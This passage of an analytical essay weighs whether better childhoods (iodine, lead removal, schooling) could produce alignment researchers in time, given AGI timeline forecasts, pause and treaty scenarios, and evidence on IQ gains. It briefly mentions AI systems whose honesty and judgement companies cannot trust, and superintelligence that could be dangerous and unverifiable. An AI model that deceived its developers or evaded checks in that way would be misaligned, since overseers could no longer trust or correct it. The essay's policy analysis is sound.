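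One way to adjust the panel's 60% for that record is to halve the time to each of its AGI dates, counting from 2026. The chance of AGI by 2050 would then equal the chance the panel now gives for 2074. That chance must lie between 40% and 80%, and would be about 60% if the panel spreads its probability evenly over the second half of the century. The chance of no AGI by 2050 would fall to about 40%, still several times Kokotajlo's figure. There is also some reason to make a smaller correction. The panel's definition of AGI involves cost and a wide range of ordinary work, and Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

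Forecasts of the time left until AGI from inside the AI companies have become shorter since October 2026. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said five to ten. He sets a high standard for AGI. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to derive general relativity. Inc. Russia reported in November that his colleague Shane Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027", but Lee complains that it gives no definition that anyone could use to score the prediction.

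These people know more than outsiders about unreleased systems. They also have reasons to sound urgent, and Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged choosing some of his words to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. The larger difficulty for a childhood programme is that their forecasts focus on the next few years. Legg's estimate leaves 35% for the years after 2028. He might put nearly all of that before 2035 or a third of it after 2050, and a child's chance of becoming a researcher in time would be quite different in the two cases.

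### Whether AI is already doing the research

If AI takes over the work of AI researchers, progress could speed up sharply, and the deadline would come sooner than past trends suggest. The AI Futures Project bases part of its forecast on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all. In the group's simple version, the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals, so the time until an automated coder arrives is

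T = d × log₂((u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

where u₀ is the uplift today, u* is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median guesses are 2, 20 and five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the summer of 2026, that gives the spring of 2028.

His starting value is the most disputed of the three. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, but Kokotajlo suspects they overestimate it. The evaluation group METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, and thought its figures were too low because engineers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Yet even 1.04 gives an answer of only 44 months. The result depends much more on whether the doubling continues. Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of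 the tasks AI can complete, give similar dates. But he and his colleagues chose the inputs to all three methods, and they concede they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

A speedup in coding also produces a smaller speedup in research. If coding takes up half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. The rest includes choosing questions, judging results and having ideas. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to tell which lines of work are promising. The tasks had verifiable answers, so they may not have tested how well the model judges questions that nobody knows how to score.

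OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). The best counter-evidence is a pair of case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), which gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and a newer model may do better. Still, they are consistent with AI taking over the coding in a research project before it can be trusted with the rest.

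Alignment might suffer from this gap more than most fields. If Benson-Tilsen is right that alignment most lacks insight, a tool that does the engineering will not supply it. Halstead also suggests that alignment problems might delay automation itself, because companies cannot hand over their engineering to systems whose honesty and judgement they do not trust.

### The case against confident short timelines

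In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen objects only to *confident* short timelines, by which he means something like a more than 80% chance of AGI within 15 years. He accepts that recent progress should lead people to expect AGI substantially sooner than they did before.

Benson-Tilsen starts from the premise that, without a particular reason to expect an invention in a particular decade, people should spread their probability for its arrival over a long period. To concentrate that probability in the next few years, they would need evidence that researchers have already found most or all of the ideas that AGI requires. People usually offer the rapid rise in AI capabilities as that evidence, but Benson-Tilsen thinks most of that rise has another explanation.

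The explanation uses psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (the capacity to work out new things). Humans used fluid intelligence to produce the text on which companies train AI models. He argues that the models acquired their abilities mostly by copying the results, which is why they tend to be good at whatever people have demonstrated many times. He thinks they remain well behind humans at learning from few examples and at forming good new concepts. If copying accounts for most of the rise, the rise is weak evidence that the models have much fluid intelligence of their own. He also doubts that AI will speed up the most important research anywhere near tenfold, because coding never held it back.

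The strongest reply in the comments on his post concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. A person can write a grader that checks answers without knowing how to reach a correct one, so the model may learn skills that no human has demonstrated. Developers can then build these skills into the next model. The commenter says the missing step is for models to identify gaps in their own abilities and write the new tasks and graders themselves, and expects the models of 2031 to be capable enough to learn this. Those models could then build their own successors and would in time accumulate as much new knowledge and skill as humanity could, which the commenter counts as actual AGI.

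Benson-Tilsen found this fairly plausible, but thought such a process might plateau many times because the models would make similar choices about what to try. The disagreement is therefore over whether AI systems can keep inventing tasks that teach them something really new. Nobody has yet shown a system doing this without people. Playtech reports that 52.4% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough. This gives Benson-Tilsen some support, although the poll was small and most respondents expected AGI soon or thought it had already arrived.

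The commenter's account leaves more time for the childhood proposal than its early date for AGI suggests. The commenter expects this form of AGI to improve slowly, perhaps more slowly than humanity does, because each round of learning requires building a new model. It might take many years to discover how to improve itself fast, and humans might discover how first. If the danger is fast self-improvement, the deadline could come long after 2031. But a child born in 2028 would not turn 22 until 2050, so the slow period would have to last about 19 years for that child to be working by then.

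Another commenter argued that Benson-Tilsen's case, which he first made in 2023 and 2025, was out of date because models now prove new theorems and find security flaws. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had never expressed much scepticism about theorem proving or computer hacking. That may be true, but it makes his view harder to test. A model that proves a new theorem cannot have copied the proof, though it may have copied the methods. If he gives such results little weight, he needs to say what a model would have to do to convince him that it had fluid intelligence. A natural test would be whether it can invent concepts that human researchers adopt.

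Benson-Tilsen's argument also applies to fewer published forecasts than its tone suggests. On the estimates above, Ord gives about a 55% chance of transformative AI within 15 years, far below the level Benson-Tilsen objects to. Kokotajlo gives about an 82% chance of top-expert AI in the same period, just above that level. Benson-Tilsen's imagined funder, who gives a 90% chance within 20 years, is slightly more confident than Kokotajlo, who gives about 87%.

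## Whether a pause could give the children time

The objection's third premise is that no pause in AI development will last long enough for the children to grow up and do their research. Many people who want to enhance human intelligence to help with alignment accept that they need a pause, and their arguments imply a very long one.

### Enhancement after a shutdown

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for shutting down frontier AI development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they recommend that after a shutdown, humanity invest in several approaches that do not rely on AI. They currently find human enhancement the most promising of these.

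Yudkowsky and Soares think that when a researcher today believes they have solved alignment, the belief is poor evidence that they have, as it was when alchemists believed they could turn lead into gold. In most fields theorists eventually learn from failure, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would catch their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. They don't want to hand the problem to AI, because an AI capable of solving it would also be capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

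This is a guess about how judgement improves beyond the range anyone has observed. Einstein spent his last decades resisting standard quantum mechanics, so even people as brilliant as he was can evidently stay attached to a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares are themselves very uncertain whether the plan would work.

They are firmer about timing, and write that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development because even people well above Einstein's level probably couldn't design an aligned superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race. A large number of such people would need years or decades to do it. The pause therefore has to cover both the total lag and the work itself. If a prenatal programme began in 2027, its first typical researcher would start in 2055. If the work then took ten years, the pause would have to last about 38 years. A genetic method that first needed ten years in the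 laboratory would require a pause of about 48 years.

Better childhood nutrition will not produce people beyond Einstein, so those who defend it as a way to solve alignment have to assume that more people of roughly today's ability could solve the problem given enough time. If so, the adults already in the field could also make use of a pause, starting on its first day.

### What a pause is for

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen calls a pause or ban a top priority, but he thinks the time is wasted if nobody is working towards a lasting solution. He compares this to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. He predicts that people who are still alive and without AGI in ten years will regret not having started on long-term solutions in 2026.

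Yudkowsky and Soares are content to leave the argument over enhancement until after a shutdown, but Benson-Tilsen would start the work now. The timing makes a large difference for a method that takes decades to produce results, because each year of work done before a pause begins is a year that the pause does not have to cover.

He also proposes that bringing a long-term solution forward by one year is worth as much as making the pause last one year longer. The solution has to be ready before the deadline, and either change adds one year to the margin between them, so both raise the chance of success equally.

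The equality holds on Benson-Tilsen's condition that there is "a single long-term out". In card games, an out is a card that could still win a losing hand. If there are two outs, an extra year of pause is worth more than speeding up one of them by a year, because the pause gives both more time. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is too hard for people of present ability, so for him the condition roughly holds. It fails for anyone who thinks today's researchers could succeed with a few more years.

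During the extra year of pause, AI must also make no progress while work on the solution continues. A childhood programme can gain only a few years at this rate, because it can start sooner but cannot make children grow up faster.

Enhanced people might also help to prolong the pause. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen says that nobody knows how to convince nearly everyone not to make AGI for 100 years, and that finding out would take more brainpower. He may be right, but ordinary people would have to maintain the pause while the first enhanced children grew up.

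### What companies have proposed and done

The best-known recent call for a slowdown is for far less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. It adds that he did not mean halting training. An earlier letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was a call to prepare for possible pacing, according to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a commentary on the debate that followed.

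Amodei (2026) has since ruled out anything longer in principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. If he is right that companies can build it safely, enhanced children would be unnecessary, in addition to arriving too late.

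The actual pauses have lasted weeks. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if security has not improved enough by January.

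Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Amodei's proposed legislation would do more. It includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. In Lifland's model, under generous assumptions, this would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If top-expert AI arrives in 2030, Kokotajlo's median date, a child helped before birth would be about 25 years too late to contribute.

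UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders answered Amodei within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit might last for decades without stopping AI development, but it would do little for the children, because an AI smarter than people, even by a limited amount, could take over most of the research they had trained for.

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, an October newsletter, reports a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaching antitrust law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord in September, agreeing to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the newsletter suggests the accord might serve as the antitrust waiver that Amodei says they need. The accord's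 four commitments cover internal controls and outside assessment, and none of them requires a company to pause.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, not just one or two. He thinks this is far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate.

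### How a treaty would end

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted an agreement of this kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

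*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such a halt might end. One condition MIRI's draft suggests is an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Under that condition, the children would have no fixed deadline. Their research could help produce the consensus, but the agreement might collapse first. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would push to satisfy any such condition, whether or not the risk had fallen.

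None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Most deal instead with a country that wants to leave early. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. He would also let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest expansion of a frontier data centre has taken. A 30-year agreement with that clause could end within four months at any point in a child's education.

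Finke also points out that a limit on computing power alone would not stop progress, because developers would go on improving their data and algorithms. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms make a given amount of it about three times as effective each year. If governments froze the first and left the second alone, a deadline T years away would move to

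T′ = T × ln(4.5 × 3) / ln 3 ≈ 2.4T

Counting from 2027, a freeze on computing power would move Kokotajlo's median from 2030 to 2034 and Ord's from 2038 to 2053. This assumes that the date depends only on those two trends, which is too simple. If the deadline is close, the freeze would gain only about four years. Partly for this reason, MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as training, although a ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on data centres.

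### Pauses of 2, 15 and 30 years

The table below covers pauses that begin in 2027 and stop all progress, with development then resuming where it left off at the same speed. Each pause therefore delays every date in a forecast by the length of the pause. The first two columns of results show who would be at work when the pause ended, using starting ages of 27 for a typical researcher and 22 for an early one. The last column gives the chance that a typical researcher helped before birth, who would start work in 2055, starts before the deadline.

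| Pause | Typical researchers at work | Early starters at work | Median deadline (Kokotajlo, Ord) | Chance for a child helped before birth (Kokotajlo, Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2030, 2038 | 8%, 30% |
| 2 years, to 2029 | Born by 2002: nobody helped as a child | Born by 2007: nobody helped as a child | 2032, 2040 | 9%, 31% |
| 15 years, to 2042 | Born by 2015: helped at 12 or older | Born by 2020: helped at 7 or older | 2045, 2053 | 19%, 46% |
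| 30 years, to 2057 | Born by 2030: includes three cohorts helped before birth | Born by 2035: includes eight such cohorts | 2060, 2068 | Near certain, if the pause holds |

A two-year pause, the length Amodei hoped for, would make almost no difference. A 16-year-old helped in 2027 would be 18 when the pause ended, and the first children helped before birth would be about one.

Fifteen years after help began, people helped at 12 would just be starting their careers, and those helped at 16 would typically have been working for four years. The first children helped before birth would be 14. For those children to have even odds of starting work in time, the pause would have to last about 17 years on Ord's forecast and 25 on Kokotajlo's.

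After a 30-year pause, the oldest of these children would be 29. If each birth cohort yielded one extra researcher, three would be at work in 2057, with at most six years of research between them. How much they achieved would depend on how long AI took to become dangerous once development resumed. Kokotajlo's median deadline would fall five years after 2055, and Ord's 13 years after, when the first cohort would be 40 and probably at its peak.

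All these figures rest on an optimistic assumption about what happens when a pause ends. If companies keep buying chips and governments allow algorithms to improve during the pause, development could resume at a much faster pace than before. Ord's forecast may already account for some slowdown, in which case the table counts part of the benefit twice.

But a long pause could matter to the proposal even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a pause that starts in 2027 and lasts 30 years, and no pause otherwise. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance that a child helped before birth starts alignment research in time rises from 8% to about 17%, and more than half of that 17% comes from the scenario with a pause. On Ord's forecast, the chance rises from 30% to about 37%. People with short timelines therefore have the most reason to think of childhood programmes as a bet on a long pause.

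### Whether a long halt would hold

A LessWrong commenter has argued that a pause would not last long enough for changes in how people raise children to help. The commenter was replying to a suggestion that raising children better was the most promising way to get more capable people. The reply describes a world in which AGI would arrive within 3 to 15 years by default and alignment was beyond any unenhanced human. Aggressive regulation could delay AGI in that world, but compliance would never be complete, and after about half a generation the risk that someone had defected on a large scale would be too high. The comment gives this period as "~ 1⁄2 generations", which could also mean one or two generations. The argument depends on which is meant, since half a generation is about 15 years and two generations are more than 50.

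The commenter offers no evidence for the limit but is right that the risk of collapse accumulates. If a halt has a constant chance *q* of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting *L* years is (1 − q)^L. At 5% a year, it has a 46% chance of lasting 15 years and a 21% chance of lasting 30. At 2%, the chances are 74% and 55%. For a pause to last long enough for the children, the annual risk of collapse would have to stay at around 2% through several changes of government in every major country.

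Ord is more hopeful. In a July 2026 interview, he argued that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China were both possible. He expects increasingly capable systems to make the dangers visible, at which point leaders would fear for their own families and countries. People who doubt that a ban or treaty is possible tend to assume that the dangers will remain abstract. He also thinks people dismiss verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the two sides needed a way to prove they were reducing their bomber fleets, and someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half on runways where the other side's spy planes could see them.

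He prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, while someone has to make the case for ending a moratorium. He concedes that a moratorium could backfire, with chips accumulating and many companies waiting just below the threshold, but says it could also become normal, discourage speculative investment and grow easier to maintain. The commenter and Ord therefore disagree largely about whether the annual risk of collapse rises or falls with time. Cheaper chips and better algorithms raise that risk by reducing what a defector needs, while habit and falling investment lower it.

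Past treaties between rivals show that a halt of either 15 or 30 years is realistic. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships for about 14 years and lapsed after Japan withdrew. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years before the United States left it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. But an agreement can stay in force while a country breaks it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. For AI, one such programme might be enough to bring on the deadline, so the half-generation limit is a reasonable worry, though it is too confident as a maximum.

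### Whether to choose environmental measures in a long pause

The main advantage of environmental measures is that they are ready now, and they would mostly keep this advantage over genetic methods even if a 30-year pause gave those methods time to mature. If strong embryo editing took ten years to develop, the first children would be born in about 2038 and would be 19 when the pause ended in 2057. To have typical researchers at work by then, the method would have to be ready by 2029. Iodised salt keeps its head start unless the pause lasts for 40 years or more.

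A long pause would help adult enhancement more than either kind of childhood intervention, provided that adult enhancement works at all. Benson-Tilsen expects it to take decades to develop, but if it took 20 years, it would be ready in 2047. That would leave a decade of the pause for people who already knew the field to use it.

Environmental measures have a political advantage, because nobody objects to removing lead from water the way people object to genetic enhancement. Ord's examples of restraint that lasts without constant policing include researchers' unwillingness to clone people or enhance them genetically. A world with norms strong enough to forbid superintelligence for 30 years might well keep its norms against genetic enhancement too, and then enhancement would remain off limits however long the pause lasted.

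Environmental measures would therefore still be a worthwhile, cheap addition to a 30-year pause, but a poor main use of it. If alignment needs people more capable than Einstein, these measures cannot produce them, and the research money should go to methods that might. If alignment needs many more competent people, a government with 30 years could train adults from the first year, but it would have to wait until 2055 for the first typical researcher whose mother had received more iodine.

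## How many more researchers better childhoods would yield

If a programme reached one in 20 American births and permanently raised each child's IQ by 3 points, each birth cohort would, on reasonable assumptions, yield less than one extra alignment researcher. Even a 3-point gain is optimistic, because few childhood measures in wealthy countries have produced one that large that lasted into adulthood.

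### Iodine and lead

The largest gain on record came from iodised salt, which American shops began selling in 1924. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2013) treated its sudden arrival as a natural experiment. Army doctors in the First World War had recorded which recruits had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid caused by iodine shortage, so their records show which parts of the country lacked iodine. The paper used the 1940s enlistment records of about 2.3 million white men to compare those born before and after 1924 in high-goitre and low-goitre areas.

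Those records rarely include a test score, but for most of the war the Army Air Forces took higher-scoring recruits, so joining them was a rough sign of ability. About 14% of all recruits joined the Army Air Forces. In the quarter of areas with the most goitre, the chance of joining rose by 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points for men born just after iodised salt arrived, compared with men from other areas. Feyrer and colleagues convert this into a gain of about 15 IQ points for the most deficient quarter of the population, or 3.5 points nationwide.

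The conversion to IQ points is uncertain. In the paper's model, a gain of 15 IQ points corresponds to a rise of 4.1 percentage points. The lowest estimate, a rise of 2.5, would mean a gain of only about 9 IQ points. The main estimates for men born in 1926 are larger than the model gives for a gain of 30 IQ points, and nobody believes the gain was that large. The paper settles on 15 partly because it agrees with earlier comparisons of iodine-deficient and non-deficient groups. The gain was probably large, but the data don't show whether it was 9 points or 15. The sudden dose of iodine also made some long-deficient thyroids dangerously overactive, and the paper attributes at least 10,000 deaths to this by 1942, mostly among older people.

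A country can get the gains from correcting iodine deficiency only once. Some Americans, including pregnant women, may still be deficient, but only mildly to moderately, according to *Iodized Salt Sales in the United States*. Trials of supplements in mildly deficient pregnant women have been disappointing. *Iodine Supplementation in Mildly Iodine-Deficient Pregnant Women* (Verhagen, Gowachirapant and colleagues, 2020) found no improvement in the development of Thai children whose mothers took iodine. *Effect of iodine supplementation in pregnancy on neurocognitive development on offspring* (Machamba, Azevedo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four trials and four cohort studies and found no significant improvement in mental development.

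These trials can't rule out a small benefit. *The effect of iodine supplementation in pregnancy on early childhood neurodevelopment* reports one that lost its funding after only 59 women had joined. Children in the iodine group scored 2.3 points lower on cognition at 18 months, but the confidence interval ran from 7.8 points lower to 3.2 points higher, so the result is compatible with a gain of 3 points. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy* reports that a meta-analysis that began with 37 studies found only two trials similar enough to combine on child development. A more recent review, *Effect of Iodine Nutrition During Pregnancy and Lactation on Child Cognitive Outcomes*, still calls the effect uncertain. I would not be surprised if the true gain in a wealthy country were one point or zero.

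Most evidence on lead is observational, since exposing children to it would be unethical. The best-known analysis, by Lanphear and colleagues in 2005, pooled data on 1,333 children from seven cohorts. Compared with similar children who had 2.4 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, those with 10 scored about 4 IQ points lower and those with 30 about 7 points lower. The harm seems to last. Feyrer and colleagues cite a study of Second World War recruits in which men who had grown up with more lead in their water scored lower on the Army's test.

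Treating children after lead exposure has not worked. In an American trial with 780 young children, a drug lowered the lead in their blood but did not improve their test scores. That counts against the earlier assumption that cleaning a city's water could help children of every age at once, because teenagers may already have suffered most of the damage. Preventing exposure works, but wealthy countries have already done most of it. The average American preschool child had about 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s and has less than 1 today. Only a small minority of children still have much higher exposure.

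### Gains that fade

Some measures seem to have large effects in young children but much smaller ones later. In the 1990s, researchers in Belarus randomly assigned 31 maternity hospitals and their clinics either to promote breastfeeding or to carry on as usual. They enrolled about 17,000 healthy infants whose mothers already intended to breastfeed. Among the children followed to age 16, 45% of the promotion group had been exclusively breastfed for at least three months, compared with 7% of the other group.

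At six and a half, children in the breastfeeding promotion group had a verbal IQ 7.5 points higher than children in the control group. *Breastfeeding during infancy and neurocognitive function in adolescence* (Yang, Martin and colleagues, 2018) reports follow-up tests of 13,427 children from the two groups at 16. By then the verbal advantage had fallen to 1.4 points, and there was no benefit to overall cognitive function.

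Part of the early gain may not have been real. The paediatricians who gave the first test knew which group each child was in, and the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 14.3 points. At 16 the teenagers took a different test, alone at a computer, and their scores correlated only weakly with the earlier ones. The later figure is the right one for predicting how many adults will do research, whether the early gain faded or was partly an error.

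Intensive early education has a similar history, though the Abecedarian Project is a well-known partial exception. The project, which began in North Carolina in the 1970s, randomly assigned 111 infants from poor families, about half of them to full-time educational childcare until they started school. The children who received the childcare had an IQ advantage of well over 10 points at age three and still had about 4 points at 21. Few programmes have been as intensive or done as well.

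The psychologist John Protzko pooled 39 randomised trials with 7,584 participants and found that gains in IQ fade after a programme ends because the treated children lose their advantage, not because the others catch up. UC Santa Barbara's *Nature Versus Nurture* describes his analysis of 985 children in the Infant Health and Development Program, in which he concluded that the programme had raised general intelligence, not just test performance, and that this gain faded too.

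The effects of childhood programmes can fade quickly. *Timing Matters*, a paper on reading programmes, cites a broad meta-analysis in which 45% of the immediate cognitive effect remained after 6 to 12 months and 18% after one to two years. Hart, Bailey and colleagues found in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* that larger initial effects also faded more. A large effect at age five is therefore a poor guide to the effect at 25.

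Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) write that landmark studies led people to expect lasting benefits that many newer studies have failed to find. Children in the older control groups mostly stayed at home, but *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* notes that control children in current studies often attend preschool themselves, which leaves less for a new programme to add.

### Extra years of school

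Ordinary schooling has a better record than any of these programmes. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points.

The range is wide because the studies used three different methods. Comparing children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school gives 5.2 points, but those children were about ten when tested, and no study had checked whether the effect lasted into adulthood. Following people for decades and adjusting for an earlier test score gives 1.2 points. Changes in the law that kept pupils in school longer give 2.1 points, and this effect showed no sign of fading in samples with an average age of up to 71. Correcting for publication bias lowers that figure to 1.4.

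The legal changes most resemble a policy a government could repeat. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes the most striking case, a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Districts adopted it at different times, so researchers could compare the scores of more than 100,000 young men on their military entrance test. Each extra year of schooling raised scores by 3.7 IQ points.

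But such a law changes the lives only of pupils who would otherwise have left at the minimum age, and hardly any future alignment researchers are among them. Most already stay in education into their twenties, so one more compulsory year at 16 would add nothing to their schooling. The evidence for adding a year at university is weaker. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the estimate of 1.2 points shrinks once one allows for error in the earlier test. People who are more able than their first score suggests tend both to study longer and to score better later, which makes university look more effective than it is. An extra year of study would also delay future researchers' work by a year.

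### From the average to the top

Nearly all these results are averages, but the proposal depends on how many people reach a very high level. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone gains Δ points, the share of people above a threshold T is

S(Δ) = 1 − Φ((T − 100 − Δ) / 15)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With T at 145, a gain of 3 points raises the share from 0.135% to 0.256%. A change in the average that nobody would notice in a classroom almost doubles the number of people at the top. This is the best statistical argument for the childhood route, and it requires the most able children to gain as much as everybody else.

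Better childhoods may raise average IQ without increasing the share of children with very high scores. For example, a measure that adds 5 IQ points for a child at 70, 3 points for a child at 100 and nothing for a child at 145 would raise the average by 3 points, but it would shrink the standard deviation from 15 to 14 and leave the share above 145 unchanged. A trial that reported only the average would show the same result for this measure as for one that added 3 points for every child.

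An IQ gain also puts fewer children above 145 when they start from a lower average. At 21, the Abecedarian control group averaged about 85 and the treated group about 90. On a bell curve, that raises the number above 145 from about 3 in 100,000 to about 12, compared with 135 in the general population. American salt iodisation is a national example. If a quarter of the country went from a mean of 85 to 100, the national share above 145 rose by about a third. If the same total gain had been spread evenly across the whole country, the share would have more than doubled.

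There is very little direct evidence about gains at the top of the IQ distribution. Feyrer and colleagues write that in iodine-deficient populations the whole distribution typically shifts downwards, which suggests that bright children lose out as well. Their own data can't confirm this, because the Air Forces' rules only separated recruits above the average from those below it, so a rise from 130 to 145 would hardly show up.

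The closest evidence on schooling comes from *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022), which studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. The benefit of schooling did not vary with family background or with a genetic score that partly predicts cognitive ability. This is mildly encouraging because it gives no sign that promising children gain less. But a sample of that size would contain only about nine children with an IQ above 145, and the genetic score can identify them only roughly. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob mention one study in which schooling did narrow the gap between stronger and weaker pupils, and they leave the question open.

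### A worked example

The number of extra researchers from one birth cohort is

N = B × r × [S(Δ) − S(0)] × e

where B is the number of births, r the share of them the programme reaches, Δ the gain that survives into adulthood, and e the share of people above the threshold who go into alignment.

The United States has roughly 3.6 million births a year, so a programme that reached 5% of them would reach 180,000 children. If these children are typical of the population and all gain 3 IQ points permanently, about 217 more of them would have an IQ above 145. If alignment research requires an IQ above 145 and one in 1,000 people above that level goes into it, the programme would add about 0.2 researchers for each year of births. The table gives results for other assumptions.

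| Share of births reached | Lasting gain | Entry rate above 145 | Extra people above 145 | Extra researchers per cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 1 in 1,000 | 217 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1 point | 1 in 1,000 | 59 | 0.06 |
| 5%, from a group with a mean of 90 | 3 points | 1 in 1,000 | 25 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 3 points | 1 in 100 | 217 | 2 |
| 100% | 3 points | 1 in 1,000 | 4,340 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 points | 1 in 100 | 1,790 | 18 |
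| 1% | 1 point | 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 0.001 |

The row that yields 18 researchers requires a lasting gain of 5 points for a fifth of all American children, and nothing in the evidence above suggests how to achieve that. The third row is more realistic than the first, because programmes for deprived children reach groups whose scores start below average. Fading would reduce the yield similarly. If only 18% of a 3-point gain survived, the first row would fall to about 30 people and 0.03 researchers.

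The entry rate is the least certain number, and it affects the result as much as any other. About 4,860 people in each American cohort would have an IQ above 145 without any programme. Persuading one more in every 1,000 of them to work on alignment would double the entry rate and add almost five researchers, more than 20 times as many as the programme in the first row.

At 0.2 researchers per cohort, a programme starting in 2027 would produce its first expected researcher in about 2059, when the fifth cohort turned 27. By the end of 2074 it would have produced about 46 researcher-years, compared with 210 in the earlier calendar, before discounting for the chance that the deadline has passed. It would have to reach about 830,000 children for each researcher. At $10 a child, each researcher would cost more than $8 million, and intensive early education costs thousands of dollars a child.

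The numbers could be larger in poorer countries, where severe deficiencies are more common. Suppose a programme reached 13 million births a year, about a tenth of the world's total, and raised their mean IQ from 96 to 100 on the same scale. That would add about 10,500 people above 145 to each cohort. If between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of them went into alignment, the field would gain one to ten extra researchers a year. The lower rate seems safer to assume while so few of these children have access to a research university. Here too, widening access might do more for alignment than raising IQ.

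### Whether IQ is the right measure

The chances of publishing and patenting seem to rise gradually with ability, so a sharp threshold at 145 is implausible. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has found that even within the top 1%, adolescents with higher scores go on to publish and patent more.

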